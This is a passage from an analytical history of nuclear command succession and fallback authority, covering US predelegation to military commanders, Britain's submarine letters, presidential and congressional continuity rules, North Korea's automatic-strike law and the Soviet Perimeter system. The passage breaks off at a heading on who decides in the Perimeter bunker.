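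The political scientist Peter Roman called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger" in a 1998 article that Burr describes as the basic study of Eisenhower's decisions. Roman asked why civilian leaders "willingly reduced their control" over something so dangerous. According to the National Security Archive, part of the reason was that presidents also meant the instructions to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange. Without instructions, a commander cut off from Washington during an attack would have had to do nothing or make up his own rules. With written limits, he at least knew which attacks were too small to answer with nuclear weapons.

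Deterrence is a weaker explanation for predelegation, because Eisenhower hid the wider instructions from almost everyone. Soviet leaders may still have guessed at them, especially after Partridge's interview.

Kennedy learned of the arrangements on 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to Eisenhower, showed him a book of advance authorisations meant to ensure that the country "could not be caught by surprise". Eleven days later Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate who faced a "substantial Russian military action" and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place because, Burr explains, he did not want to go against a major military decision by the man who had commanded the D-Day landings.

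Eisenhower and Bundy both worried about much the same situation, in which an officer under attack could not reach the president. Eisenhower feared that the president would be dead and the officer would have no authority to respond, while Bundy feared that the officer would respond even though the president was still alive. The limits Bundy summarised in 1964 partly addressed his concern, because they did not allow an officer defending troops in Europe to strike the Soviet Union. However, nuclear explosions on a European battlefield could still have led to a larger war.

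The instructions were therefore in force during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American planners feared an attack on Florida by Soviet bombers based in Cuba. The rules for the Florida area allowed only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, the head of North American air defence, reminded the Joint Chiefs that he already had authority to use nuclear weapons in certain cases and asked whether the rules changed that authority. They replied that forces around Florida were to stay non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack.

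Gerhart also told them that Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile units in most places had no conventional warheads. A general in the Pentagon's war room asked whether this was true and learned that it mostly was. The missiles sent to Florida did have them, but across most of the country, leaders who wanted a non-nuclear defence would have had few weapons for it. The National Security Archive concludes from Bright's research that top officials had not realised how heavily their air-defence plans relied on nuclear weapons.

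By January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest". The National Security Archive reports that he worried a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He wanted only the president to decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions. Reviewers removed his memorandum's one observation about them before releasing the document.

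### Furtherance

On 26 March 1964 Johnson approved the updated instructions, which by then had the code name Furtherance. Later that year Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent, brought up predelegation in the presidential campaign, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

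In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended a substantial revision of the predelegation instructions. According to the White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, reminded Johnson on 14 October that standing instructions covered the release of nuclear weapons if the president "has been killed or cannot be found". Clifford said these instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked.

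Clifford proposed that the response should target one country or the other, not both, and that it could be limited, because an attack might be small or accidental. The response to a conventional attack would be conventional instead of nuclear. The commanders would also receive a second document summarizing nuclear agreements with foreign governments. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

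Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that the old instructions required the strike on both the Soviet Union and China even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. For a sense of scale, the Joint Chiefs estimated in 1961 that the full force assigned to the first American nuclear war plan would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China.

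Clifford's description is hard to reconcile with the earlier documents. The order to the Strategic Air Command from about 1959 allowed retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible". Bundy's 1964 summary named only the Soviet Union as a target for retaliation, and if forces abroad were attacked, it allowed a response only against the attacking forces. Officials may have changed the instructions in between. A list of withheld papers shows that the White House and the State and Defense Departments corresponded about Furtherance from 1965 to 1967.

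The instructions may also have specified who could retaliate and left the method to the war plan. The plan adopted in 1960 called for one massive attack on every country in the Soviet bloc, including China. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that including China was "unfair" if it had done nothing to invite an attack. A later version let the president spare particular countries, but Burr infers that the 1964 instructions did not explicitly tell commanders to spare China. An officer acting in place of a dead president might therefore have carried out the whole plan.

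Burr describes the pre-1968 response as automatic or nearly so, but officers still had to release the weapons, so it was not a dead-hand system. The instructions fixed the size and direction of the strike in advance. Predelegation can limit what a fallback holder may do or what he has to decide. Johnson's 1968 revision made a mistake less catastrophic by reducing the likely destruction, but it left more to the officer's judgement. He now had to decide which country had attacked and how large a response it deserved, perhaps with Washington destroyed and communications failing.

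According to Burr, the revised instructions also set out how "personal authority" would pass to someone else if any of four commanders was unavailable: the heads of continental air defence, the Strategic Air Command, the Pacific Command and the European Command. An enemy that knew about predelegation would have had good reason to attack these officers as well as the president, so the instructions added a second fallback.

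Eisenhower limited lower-level commanders because he worried about more officers being able to use the authority at the same time. A rule that passes the authority on only when the first holder is missing still keeps one holder in each command, at least if everyone knows who is missing. The released material does not show how the rules dealt with a commander who was alive but out of contact.

### Britain's deputies, bombers and sealed letters

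Britain began with a similar arrangement. Gower (2020), a retired rear admiral who worked on British nuclear command from 2008 to 2014, writes that authority to release nuclear weapons lay with the prime minister, then with ministers chosen as deputies and, as a last resort, with the Royal Air Force officer who commanded the bombers. The government also prepared an alternative headquarters outside London from which surviving ministers could authorise retaliation.

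The authority delegated to Britain's bomber commander covered a substantial force. Len Scott estimates in *Air Power Review* that in 1962 Britain could attack the Soviet Union with a nuclear force comparable to the one the Soviet Union could use against the United States. As in America, one officer could therefore have had to decide whether to begin destruction on a national scale. But the British commander was last in line to decide, after ministers the prime minister had chosen for the task.

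Britain moved its main nuclear force to submarines in the late 1960s. This made the force hard for an enemy to find, but the government could also have trouble reaching a submarine on patrol. Naval Gazing (2026), a naval history site, explains that Britain had no clear constitutional line of succession, so the prime minister named two "nuclear deputies" who could decide in an emergency. By the early 1970s, planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy the whole command system, including the deputies. Prime ministers therefore began sending each submarine a sealed letter, to be opened if the crew concluded that such an attack had happened.

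Britain still gives its submarine commanders instructions in advance. According to Forces News, each of its four nuclear-armed submarines carries an identical handwritten letter, kept in a safe inside another safe, with the prime minister's instructions in case a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. Forces News reports that the prime minister can instruct the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible.

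These options are different kinds of fallback. Telling the commander to use his own judgement is predelegation in the American sense, because he has to decide whether to fire. An order to retaliate leaves him to judge only whether the attack has happened. If the letter forbids retaliation, the fallback is fail-safe. Placing the submarine under an ally's command hands the decision to a government that still functions.

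Because the letter is secret, it can help deter an attack even if it forbids retaliation. An enemy who killed the prime minister could not know what the letter in the safe said and would have to allow for a retaliatory strike. American secrecy before 1964 did less to deter attack because it hid the existence of the wider instructions as well as their contents.

A letter keeps the most important choice in civilian hands, but the prime minister has to make that choice without knowing what will happen later. A letter written for a deliberate Soviet attack might be opened after an accidental launch, or after a war in which the surviving population wanted the fighting to stop. The crew, hidden at sea, would also have to decide whether Britain had been destroyed, and much of their evidence would be silence. The commander in the Atlantic faced the same problem in 1959, but he could try more channels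 without giving away his position.

The two countries also renewed their instructions differently. In Britain, the letters lapse when a prime minister leaves office, so each successor has to decide what to write in new ones. Kennedy could keep Eisenhower's instructions by doing nothing, and by Burr's account he kept them partly out of deference to Eisenhower.

### What the redactions hide

Outsiders can study how the British system works, but they cannot check what prime ministers have chosen. Pashby, in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*, reports that the Ministry of Defence does not keep letters once new ones have replaced them. The Cabinet Office, which administers the letters, has said that it does not hold those by previous prime ministers either.

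The American papers survive, but large parts remain secret. Burr reports that the Defense Department apparently opposed full release of the 1959–60 instructions because some of the text related to current war plans. The surviving versions for individual commanders omit the limits on how those commanders were to retaliate. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* leaves out four pages. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether Eisenhower's precautions had gaps, or whether the missing pages contained safeguards that would make the orders look more cautious.

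An earlier, partial release of the 1968 notes, the State Department's *Notes of Meeting* (1968), was misleading. It kept Rostow's remark that the old arrangement was dangerous but omitted all three changes, so readers could see that the advisers had been alarmed but not that the danger was a full strike on two countries. The complete text came out in 2012, nine years after the National Security Archive first asked for it. It does not explain what Clifford meant by a limited response, and the 1968 instructions themselves remain largely classified.

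Secrecy also hampered the government. According to Burr, even people who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in American nuclear command could not discuss predelegation. These analysts were best placed to notice that a commander might mistake a network failure for an attack.

Nobody outside the government knows for certain how long the American arrangements lasted. Nixon inherited Furtherance, but the released documents do not show whether he changed it. Ellsberg said in 1977 that he had heard that Nixon renewed the authorisation with some modifications. The National Security Archive cites research by Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, indicating that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s.

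Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether any form of predelegation survived or whether plans to preserve the line of succession had replaced it. Edelman (2026) argues in *The Three-Body Problem* that Chinese and Russian weapons have revived fears of decapitation, the threat predelegation was meant to address, which American officials last took seriously in the early 1980s. He recommends updated continuity plans, regular exercises involving senior leaders, and mobile command posts that could survive an attack.

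## Statutes and directives: succession, devolution and automatic retaliation

Predelegation lets officers act when nobody is exercising the president's powers. A government can instead try to fill the office, or move its work elsewhere, quickly enough that officers never need that authority. American officials began to develop continuity plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, which Burr describes as another attempt to make presidential authority survive an attack. Much of the law behind succession and devolution is public, so outsiders can see who takes over, who decides when, and who may object.

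### The line of succession

The US Constitution makes the vice president the first successor and lets Congress declare "what Officer shall then act as President" if neither the president nor the vice president can serve. Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the Speaker of the House of Representatives comes after the vice president, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate, who is by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party. The heads of the executive departments come next, beginning with the secretaries of state, the treasury and defence. With today's 15 departments, the line contains 18 people.

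The Act replaces one decision-maker with another, so one person can still order a nuclear strike. It appoints nobody to establish that the people higher on the list are dead. Doctors can establish this after a heart attack, but if a bomb destroyed Washington, a cabinet secretary might take the oath while the Speaker was alive and out of contact. A Speaker or president pro tempore who later becomes available can displace a secretary who is acting as president, but a higher-ranking secretary cannot. This is a form of recall, but it could also change the commander in chief in the middle of a war.

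Nearly everyone on the list works in Washington, and most of them sit in the same room when the president addresses Congress. By custom, though no law requires it, one member of the cabinet stays away under guard as the designated survivor. This protects the office, but the survivor need not have any particular level of experience. If an attack killed everyone in the Capitol, a secretary of agriculture could have sole authority over nuclear weapons within the hour. In 2009 the Continuity of Government Commission, a private panel created by two Washington think tanks after the attacks of September 2001, recommended adding successors who live outside the capital.

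The commission also wanted to remove the two congressional leaders from the list. The legal scholars Akhil Reed Amar and Vikram David Amar had argued in 1995 that including legislators was unconstitutional. In their reading, the "Officer" whom Congress may name must hold an executive or judicial post, and the Constitution forbids members of Congress to hold such posts while they keep their seats. They also saw a conflict of interest in impeachments, because a Speaker could become president if one succeeded. If the Speaker belongs to the other party, an assassin could reverse the result of an election by killing the president and vice president.

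Defenders of the Act reply that Congress put the same two leaders in the line of succession in 1792, when many of the Constitution's framers were still in government, and that the Constitution refers to the Speaker as one of the House's officers. President Truman, who asked for the 1947 Act, thought an elected politician had a better claim to the presidency than someone the last president had appointed. But the framers did not all agree with the 1792 law, since James Madison objected to it at the time.

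No court has settled the matter, because nobody below the vice president has ever had to take over. After a decapitation strike, a Speaker could claim the presidency under the statute while a secretary of state claimed it under the Constitution. Commanders would have to choose between them before a court could rule.

### When the president is alive but cannot act

The 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers a president who is ill, unconscious or otherwise unable to serve. The president can hand power to the vice president in writing, before surgery for example, and take it back the same way. If the president does not hand over power, the vice president and a majority of the department heads (eight of 15) can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president takes over at once. Congress may by law give the department heads' role in this declaration to another body.

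A president who disagrees can reclaim power by declaring in writing that no inability exists. If the vice president and a majority of the secretaries object within four days, Congress has up to 21 days to decide. The president returns unless two thirds of both houses side with the vice president.

The vice president gains power under this procedure only if eight cabinet secretaries agree, and the president can contest the decision before Congress, a much larger body. Under the weakest-path rule, misusing the procedure takes nine people. These protections work only if the people involved are alive and able to confer. Nobody can start the process if the vice president is dead, and lawyers disagree about whether acting secretaries may vote in place of dead ones.

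### The chain of command and the missing Speaker

The line of succession determines who becomes president, while the military chain of command determines who passes the president's orders to the forces. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the chain runs from the president to the secretary of defence and then to the commanders of the major combat commands, unless the president directs otherwise. The secretary is therefore second in the chain of command but sixth in the line of succession. If the president dies, the secretary should take orders from the new president, who may have had no part in military planning until that day.

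American officials did not always distinguish between the two lines. On 4 March 1964 the Joint Chiefs briefed President Johnson on the updated predelegation instructions, and his military aide, General Chester Clifton, took notes. According to those notes, the vice president would take charge if commanders were "unable to get President". If there was "no V.P.", then "the power is in McNamara's hands", a reference to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. Johnson had left the vice presidency vacant when he succeeded Kennedy, and the law provided no way to fill it before 1967, so authority would have passed directly from Johnson to McNamara.

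Burr points out that this was "not strictly by the book", because the Speaker was next in line. The 1947 Act placed the Speaker, the president pro tempore and the secretaries of state and the treasury ahead of McNamara. Burr's explanation is that Johnson and his advisers assumed the power belonged to the "National Command Authority", made up of the president and the secretary of defence.

The notes can also be read as a plan for predelegation. A president may authorise his defence secretary to act when he cannot be reached, without making the secretary president. The arrangement was also practical, because McNamara already knew the war plans and worked in the building where the orders would be issued. But if Johnson had been dead rather than out of reach, the Speaker, John McCormack, would have been entitled to act as president and overrule McNamara. A commander who followed the notes would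 not have known to look for McCormack.

### Several presidents in waiting

In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly prepared for the destruction of Washington by training replacement governments. The journalist James Mann described the programme in 2004. In a crisis, three teams would leave the capital for different places, so that if the Soviet Union found and destroyed one, another could take its place. Each team had a cabinet member ready to act as president, an experienced chief of staff and several dozen officials. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then the head of a drug company, rehearsed the role of chief of staff, which each had held in the White House in the 1970s.

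According to Mann, the plan would in some circumstances have replaced the legal order of succession with a secret procedure. One participant told him that the planners had considered whether to re-establish Congress after a nuclear attack and had decided it would be easier to operate without it. The planners valued speed, and a cabinet member at a prepared site with working radios could take command at once, while a surviving Speaker might be impossible to find. The cabinet members on the teams were already in the line of succession, so the plan changed the order more than it changed who was eligible.

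The critics' stronger complaint was that an administration had decided in private which of its own members might inherit the presidency, and that neither Congress nor the courts could challenge a procedure they did not know existed. The Speaker in those years was a Democrat, so skipping the congressional leaders could also have kept the presidency in Republican hands, contrary to the statute.

Having three teams made it more likely that one would survive, but it also meant that more than one cabinet member could claim the presidency. If an attack cut their communications without killing anyone, each would hear nothing from the other two and might conclude that he was now president. The statute ranks the secretaries, but a secretary can use the ranking only if he knows which of the others are alive. Mann reported that the planners also wondered how a little-known secretary would convince foreign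 governments that he was in command. One idea was for him to order an American submarine to surface, to show that the forces obeyed him.

### An agency's work, from trigger to recall

For agencies below the president, FEMA's detailed public rules require written orders of succession and delegations of authority. An order of succession ranks positions instead of named people, so it stays current when people change jobs. A delegation of authority gives an official the legal power to perform specific duties, sets limits on that power, and specifies whether the official may pass it on. An official who becomes acting head under an order of succession may have no authority to sign documents without a delegation.

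An agency might pay pensions from Washington and keep a reserve group in Denver. If an explosion cuts off the headquarters and the agency's criteria for a passive trigger are met, the Denver staff start issuing payments. FEMA requires the agency to train them every year, have them test the necessary systems from their own site and keep a roster that includes alternates. The highest available official on the order of succession becomes acting head, wherever that person is.

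Meanwhile, a separate group of headquarters staff travels to an alternate site. Under FEMA's sample appointment letter, these staff must start work within 12 hours and may have to stay for up to 30 days. An agency may use devolution as a stopgap until they arrive. It also has 12 hours to account for its emergency personnel and five days to account for all employees in the affected area. Denver could therefore run the agency for up to 12 hours before anyone knew whether the leaders in Washington had survived.

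The return to normal is called reconstitution. Each agency must appoint a reconstitution manager, who assesses the damage to staff, buildings and records and proposes a plan. Once the agency's leaders approve it, work moves in stages to the old headquarters or a new one, and the emergency staff return to their usual jobs. FEMA recommends that the manager have no other emergency role and requires the reconstitution team to be separate from the emergency teams, so that the people preparing the handover are not the ones who will lose power when it happens. The nuclear instructions lacked this safeguard. However, the manager only advises, so an acting head who wanted to stay could delay approval.

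As with the presidency, authority over the agency passes to one person, but outsiders have a better chance of contesting the transfer. The Vacancies Reform Act limits who may temporarily fill a post that needs Senate confirmation and for how long. A dispute at the Department of Homeland Security shows how much can depend on the wording of a succession order. In April 2019 the departing secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, tried to change who would replace her, but she amended the list that applied if a disaster made the secretary unavailable, not the one that applied if the secretary resigned. By August 2020 Kevin McAleenan and his successor, Chad Wolf, had run the department for 16 months. That month the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that McAleenan had become acting secretary under the wrong list, which also undermined Wolf's claim to the post.

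The presidential policy above these rules has changed since FEMA published its directive in August 2024. President Biden issued a new National Continuity Policy on 19 January 2025, his last full day in office. The same day, the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) repealed five of the eight sections of a continuity order that President Trump had signed in 2020. It also replaced that order's Executive Committee with a "Restricted Principals Committee" described in the new policy. Two months later, with Trump back in office, a White House order listed both of Biden's documents for review. None of these changes could alter the line of succession, which only Congress can change.

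### A legislature that can lower its own quorum

The House of Representatives has a written fallback for a literal quorum, the majority of members that the Constitution requires to be present before the House can do business. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, that means 218 members when all 435 seats are filled and 217 when the membership has dropped to 432. The House counts only members who are chosen, sworn and living, so deaths lower the quorum automatically, but injuries and disappearances do not. After an attack on 300 members of a full House, the other 135 could pass legislation if the 300 had died, but not if they were in hospital.

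In January 2005 the House adopted a "provisional quorum" to deal with this problem. The full text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The procedure begins with a motion to compel absent members to attend, followed by these steps:

1. The House calls its members for a total of more than 72 hours, not counting recesses, without reaching a quorum.
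2. The Sergeant-at-Arms, the House's chief security officer, gives the Speaker and the leaders of both parties a "catastrophic quorum failure report".
3. The Speaker consults the two party leaders about the report and announces its contents.
4. The House calls its members for more than another 24 hours and still has no quorum.

The members who answer the last call become the "provisional number", and a majority of them is a quorum. The table shows the effect on a House of 435.

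| What has happened | Members able to attend | Ordinary quorum | Provisional quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 have died | 135 | 68 | Not needed |
| 300 are missing or injured | 135 | 218 | 68 |
| 400 are missing or injured | 35 | 218 | 18 |

The rule sets no minimum for the last call. House precedents require at least 15 members to be present for the opening motion. If only those 15 answered the last call, eight of them would be a quorum and five votes could pass a bill.

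Unlike dynamic voting, this procedure works after a sudden loss because the House approved the reduction years in advance, while it had a full quorum. Others only have to certify the facts.

The Sergeant-at-Arms certifies those facts in a report, which must attribute the absences to a natural disaster, an attack, contagion or a similar calamity. It must name members who are incapacitated, otherwise unable to attend or unaccounted for, and former members whose seats are vacant. The Sergeant-at-Arms prepares the report after consulting Congress's physician, the Clerk of the House, and health and law-enforcement officials, and updates it every legislative day. But the House majority chooses the Sergeant-at-Arms. The Congressional Record (2005) shows that the House rejected the minority's candidate for the post on the day it adopted the rule.

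The Speaker's announcement cannot be appealed. The Speaker must consult the minority leader but does not need the minority's consent, as critics complained in Roll Call's *Baird, Rohrabacher Revisit Quorum Rules Changes* (2005). In principle, then, two officials from the same side could open the fallback. They would still struggle to fake the trigger, because any absent member who is alive and free can help disprove it by coming to the chamber during four days of calls. An attacker who held members captive or blocked the roads would be a greater danger, since those absences would be real.

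The rule also bars a small House from using the provisional quorum to vacate the seat of a member who is fit to serve but unable to attend, so the survivors cannot expel absent opponents and make their own majority permanent. The provisional number rises whenever another member appears, and the ordinary quorum returns once enough members are present to meet it, without a recall order or anyone's consent. A separate federal law speeds up elections to fill the empty seats by generally giving states 49 days to hold them if the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies.

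### Can a rule override the Constitution?

The main objection was that the House had no power to make this change. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican, failed to persuade his party to drop the provision. His chief of staff said in Roll Call's *GOP Blocks Efforts to Halt Change to Quorum Rule* (2005) that Rohrabacher thought it "blatantly unconstitutional". On this argument, if the Constitution requires a majority, a House without one cannot pass laws, even if its rules allow it. The Constitution allows a smaller number only to adjourn or compel absent members to attend.

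David Dreier, the Republican chairman of the Rules Committee, replied that the framers had meant the government to survive unforeseen disasters. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's view that every government should "contain in itself the means of its own preservation". He also cited Walter Dellinger, acting solicitor general under President Clinton, but Dellinger was the only constitutional scholar to testify before the committee. *Dreier Calls Quorum Change a Priority* (2004) reported that all but one of about six other experts Roll Call had contacted were highly sceptical, and most called the proposal flatly unconstitutional.

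Dreier's side has a better argument from long practice than from Hamilton's general principle. The Constitution does not specify what the majority is a majority of, and the House had already decided to leave out empty seats. Leaving out members who cannot attend could be seen as a further step. But unlike a dead member, one in hospital still represents several hundred thousand people, might have voted no, and could return and object to what the House did.

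Brian Baird, a Democrat, had proposed avoiding the constitutional problem with an amendment. Roll Call's *Baird Amendment Goes Down in Flames* (2004) describes his plan, under which governors would have appointed temporary members from lists the members had drawn up in advance. The Continuity of Government Commission had also called for an amendment to allow temporary replacements. Baird's plan would have refilled the quorum instead of shrinking it, so a few survivors would not have controlled the House. But it would also have put unelected people in a chamber whose members have always been elected. The House voted it down by a wide margin.

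When Baird challenged the provisional quorum rule in the U.S. House in January 2005, nobody ruled on whether the rule was constitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Procedures in the 109th Congress* explains that the Speaker does not decide constitutional questions, so the House voted to proceed despite the objection. Four months later, Baird introduced *H. Res. 284* (2005) to repeal the rule, which remained in force. Marquette (2020), in *What's in a House quorum?*, reported that the rule had passed 220 to 195 and that, by June 2020, nobody had used it or challenged it in court.

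A dispute during the coronavirus pandemic suggests that courts might dismiss a challenge to the provisional quorum. In May 2020 the House's Democratic majority let absent members vote through colleagues and counted them towards the quorum. Each member could act for up to ten others, so 20 people in the chamber could count as 220, two more than a quorum of the full House. Republicans sued, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because the Constitution protects legislative acts from such lawsuits. Unlike the provisional quorum, proxy voting requires the absent members to be alive and able to choose someone to act for them.

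### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, has sole authority over its nuclear weapons, so his death could leave the country unable to use them even if they were intact. A September 2022 law addresses this by ordering a strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack places the nuclear command system "in danger". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that North Korea had not announced such a provision before.

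The North Korean law has a looser trigger than the American retaliation orders of about 1959, which required evidence of a nuclear attack or, in the Atlantic commander's case, the failure of every means of communication. The law requires only danger to the command system, which a conventional air raid on a communications centre might create. According to Burr, the American instructions in force until October 1968 also called for a full nuclear response to a conventional attack, but only if the president had been killed or could not be found. The North Korean clause does not specify who judges the danger or how anyone could stop the strike if Kim turned out to be alive.

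Despite the wording, people probably remain involved. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) points to another clause, under which a command organisation whose members Kim appoints assists him "in the whole course" from decision to execution. The analysis concludes that Kim would probably prepare an order in advance to fire available weapons at assigned targets, and that survivors would not be meant to reconsider it. Such a plan is more like a British letter ordering retaliation than a machine that launches by itself. Analysts have disagreed about how much the survivors could decide. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* suggested that a senior official might authorise the strike, while APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* judged that the new organisation's role would be "very nominal".

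38 North's analysis also explains why a dictator might prefer an automatic strike to a successor. Naming an heir in advance could create a rival, and giving generals conditional authority would imply that they were fit to make the decision. Kim has replaced his senior commanders unusually often, which suggests that he does not trust them. A successor might also decide to save himself by not retaliating, and an enemy who expected that would have less to fear from killing Kim. If the order is fixed in advance, nobody can gain the power to choose by killing the leader. But nobody would have the authority to end the war either, whereas a successor could negotiate.

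In March 2026 North Korea revised its constitution and added a more flexible option. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that South Korea's government released the text in May and North Korea published it in November. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's highest policy-making body, and says he "may" delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. The commentary in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) says he "should" delegate, but its own translation of the article has "may", which leaves Kim free never to delegate.

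The Institute for the Study of War suggests that North Korea needs this option partly because it has spread its weapons across more mobile launchers. Crews hiding in remote areas could lose contact with Kim even if he survived. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only publicises plans that had existed for years. The wording in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* is almost identical to that of the 2022 law, although some reports presented the automatic strike as new in 2026. The News International also quotes the historian Andrei Lankov, who thought the strikes on Iran's leaders earlier in the year were a "wake-up call" for North Korea.

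If Kim did delegate authority, it would pass to a group, but Article 89 does not require a minimum number of the group's members to agree. Other institutions could not easily contest his arrangements. According to 38 North, the revised constitution ended the assembly's power to remove Kim from office and allows him to dismiss assembly members.

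## Testimony about the Soviet Perimeter system

North Korea has announced an automatic strike but has not explained how it would work. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, but after the Cold War some of the men who had built and run it described it to foreigners in detail. They broadly agree about the machinery but disagree about whether people in a bunker would decide to launch or the system, once switched on, would launch automatically.

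### The witnesses

Historians have few documents on Perimeter comparable to Eisenhower's instructions, so they rely on what people remembered and were willing to say. The most important witness was Valery Yarynich, a colonel and communications specialist in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated Soviet land-based missiles. David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the arms race, told Yarynich's story in an obituary published by West Hawaii Today. In November 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel under the Urals, where he managed to get a radio signal out through the mountain from a new command post. The next year he got the job of perfecting Perimeter, a troubled, partly automatic launch system that went on combat duty in 1985.

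In the early 1990s Yarynich cautiously shared details with Bruce Blair, a Brookings analyst who also studied American predelegation. Blair (1993) then described the system publicly in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* article. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had corroborated key details. Hoffman also talked with Yarynich while researching his book. Blair's and Hoffman's accounts of the bunker crew differ, although Yarynich was a source for both.

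A second body of testimony comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with former Soviet officials, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, collected. Four of the officials discussed an automatic launch system, which they or their interviewer called the Dead Hand:

- Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems
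- Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on strategic arms to the Communist Party's Central Committee
- Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the main missile research institute
- Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the head of the General Staff, the military high command, on doctrine

The interview records vary in quality. Hines and colleagues often worked from notes or memory because several witnesses disliked tape recorders. They also tried to question witnesses separately, so that none would influence another's answers, but could not always arrange it. Korobushin's interview took place in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. These two men gave the firmest testimony that the automatic system existed, and their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had spoken separately.

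### From activation to launch

Soviet planners took up the two halves of the "always/never" requirement in turn. Danilevich said they first worked on preventing unauthorised launches and then turned to "the opposite question", how to guarantee that the weapons would be launched. They had reason to worry about the second. Only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack, while the Rocket Forces' research institute estimated 10 per cent.

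Blair explained how Perimeter worked by describing a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The General Staff first activated the system by sending a "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. In a real crisis, the message would probably have gone from the General Staff's underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south.

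The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The General Staff held these codes to stop lower ranks from launching without authorization, so the bunker crew could not send a valid launch order until the General Staff had activated the station. After that, the station could work on its own during a nuclear attack.

Perimeter's equipment then had to establish that an attack had happened and that the high command had gone. According to Blair, electronic devices registered any break in communications with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby. Yarynich later gave an American journalist a fuller version of the sequence:

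1. Has a high official switched the system on?
2. Do the sensors indicate that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil?
3. If so, does any link to the General Staff's war room still work?
4. If a link works, do the sensors detect further signs of attack within a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour?

If a link was working and no further signs of attack appeared, the system shut down, on the assumption that somebody who could order retaliation was still alive. If no link was working, it immediately gave the crew in the bunker the authority to launch.

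The shutdown is a form of recall that needs no order from above. The bunker crew would have no authority while the leadership could still reach it, just as the American commanders of 1959 lost theirs once they regained contact with the president. One working line would be enough to prevent a mistaken transfer. But the bomb that set off the sensors might also cut the lines, so a single explosion in the wrong place could satisfy both conditions.

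The station then had to get a launch order to missiles scattered over thousands of miles, even if the attack had wrecked the normal network. In Blair's account, it assembled the order, including unlock codes, and sent it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of bombs. They would record the order, launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the signal to fire.

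In the test, the station sent its order to an SS-20 rocket at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of a group of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to one of them. That missile left its silo and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

In a war, the signal could launch missiles without help from the crews beside them. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, reports from Hoffman's book that many officers who received a launch order in exercises tried to call headquarters to confirm it. After an accidental alert, all but one did nothing or called to ask whether the order was genuine. Planners saw this habit as a delay that could ruin retaliation. Perimeter bypassed it, which also removed a protection against false orders.

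The test suggests that the last part of the sequence worked, because one rocket relayed an order and a distant missile responded. It reveals much less about the bunker, because American trackers could not tell from the two flights whether an officer in the radio station had been free to refuse. Nobody exploded a nuclear weapon for the test, so the organisers must have simulated the attack or skipped the check for nuclear explosions. They also used an SS-20 as the command rocket, whereas Blair wrote that the operational transmitters were on SS-17 and SS-25 rockets. Engineers tested a command rocket based on the SS-17 in seven flights between 1979 and 1986, six of them fully successful.

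### Who decides in the bunker

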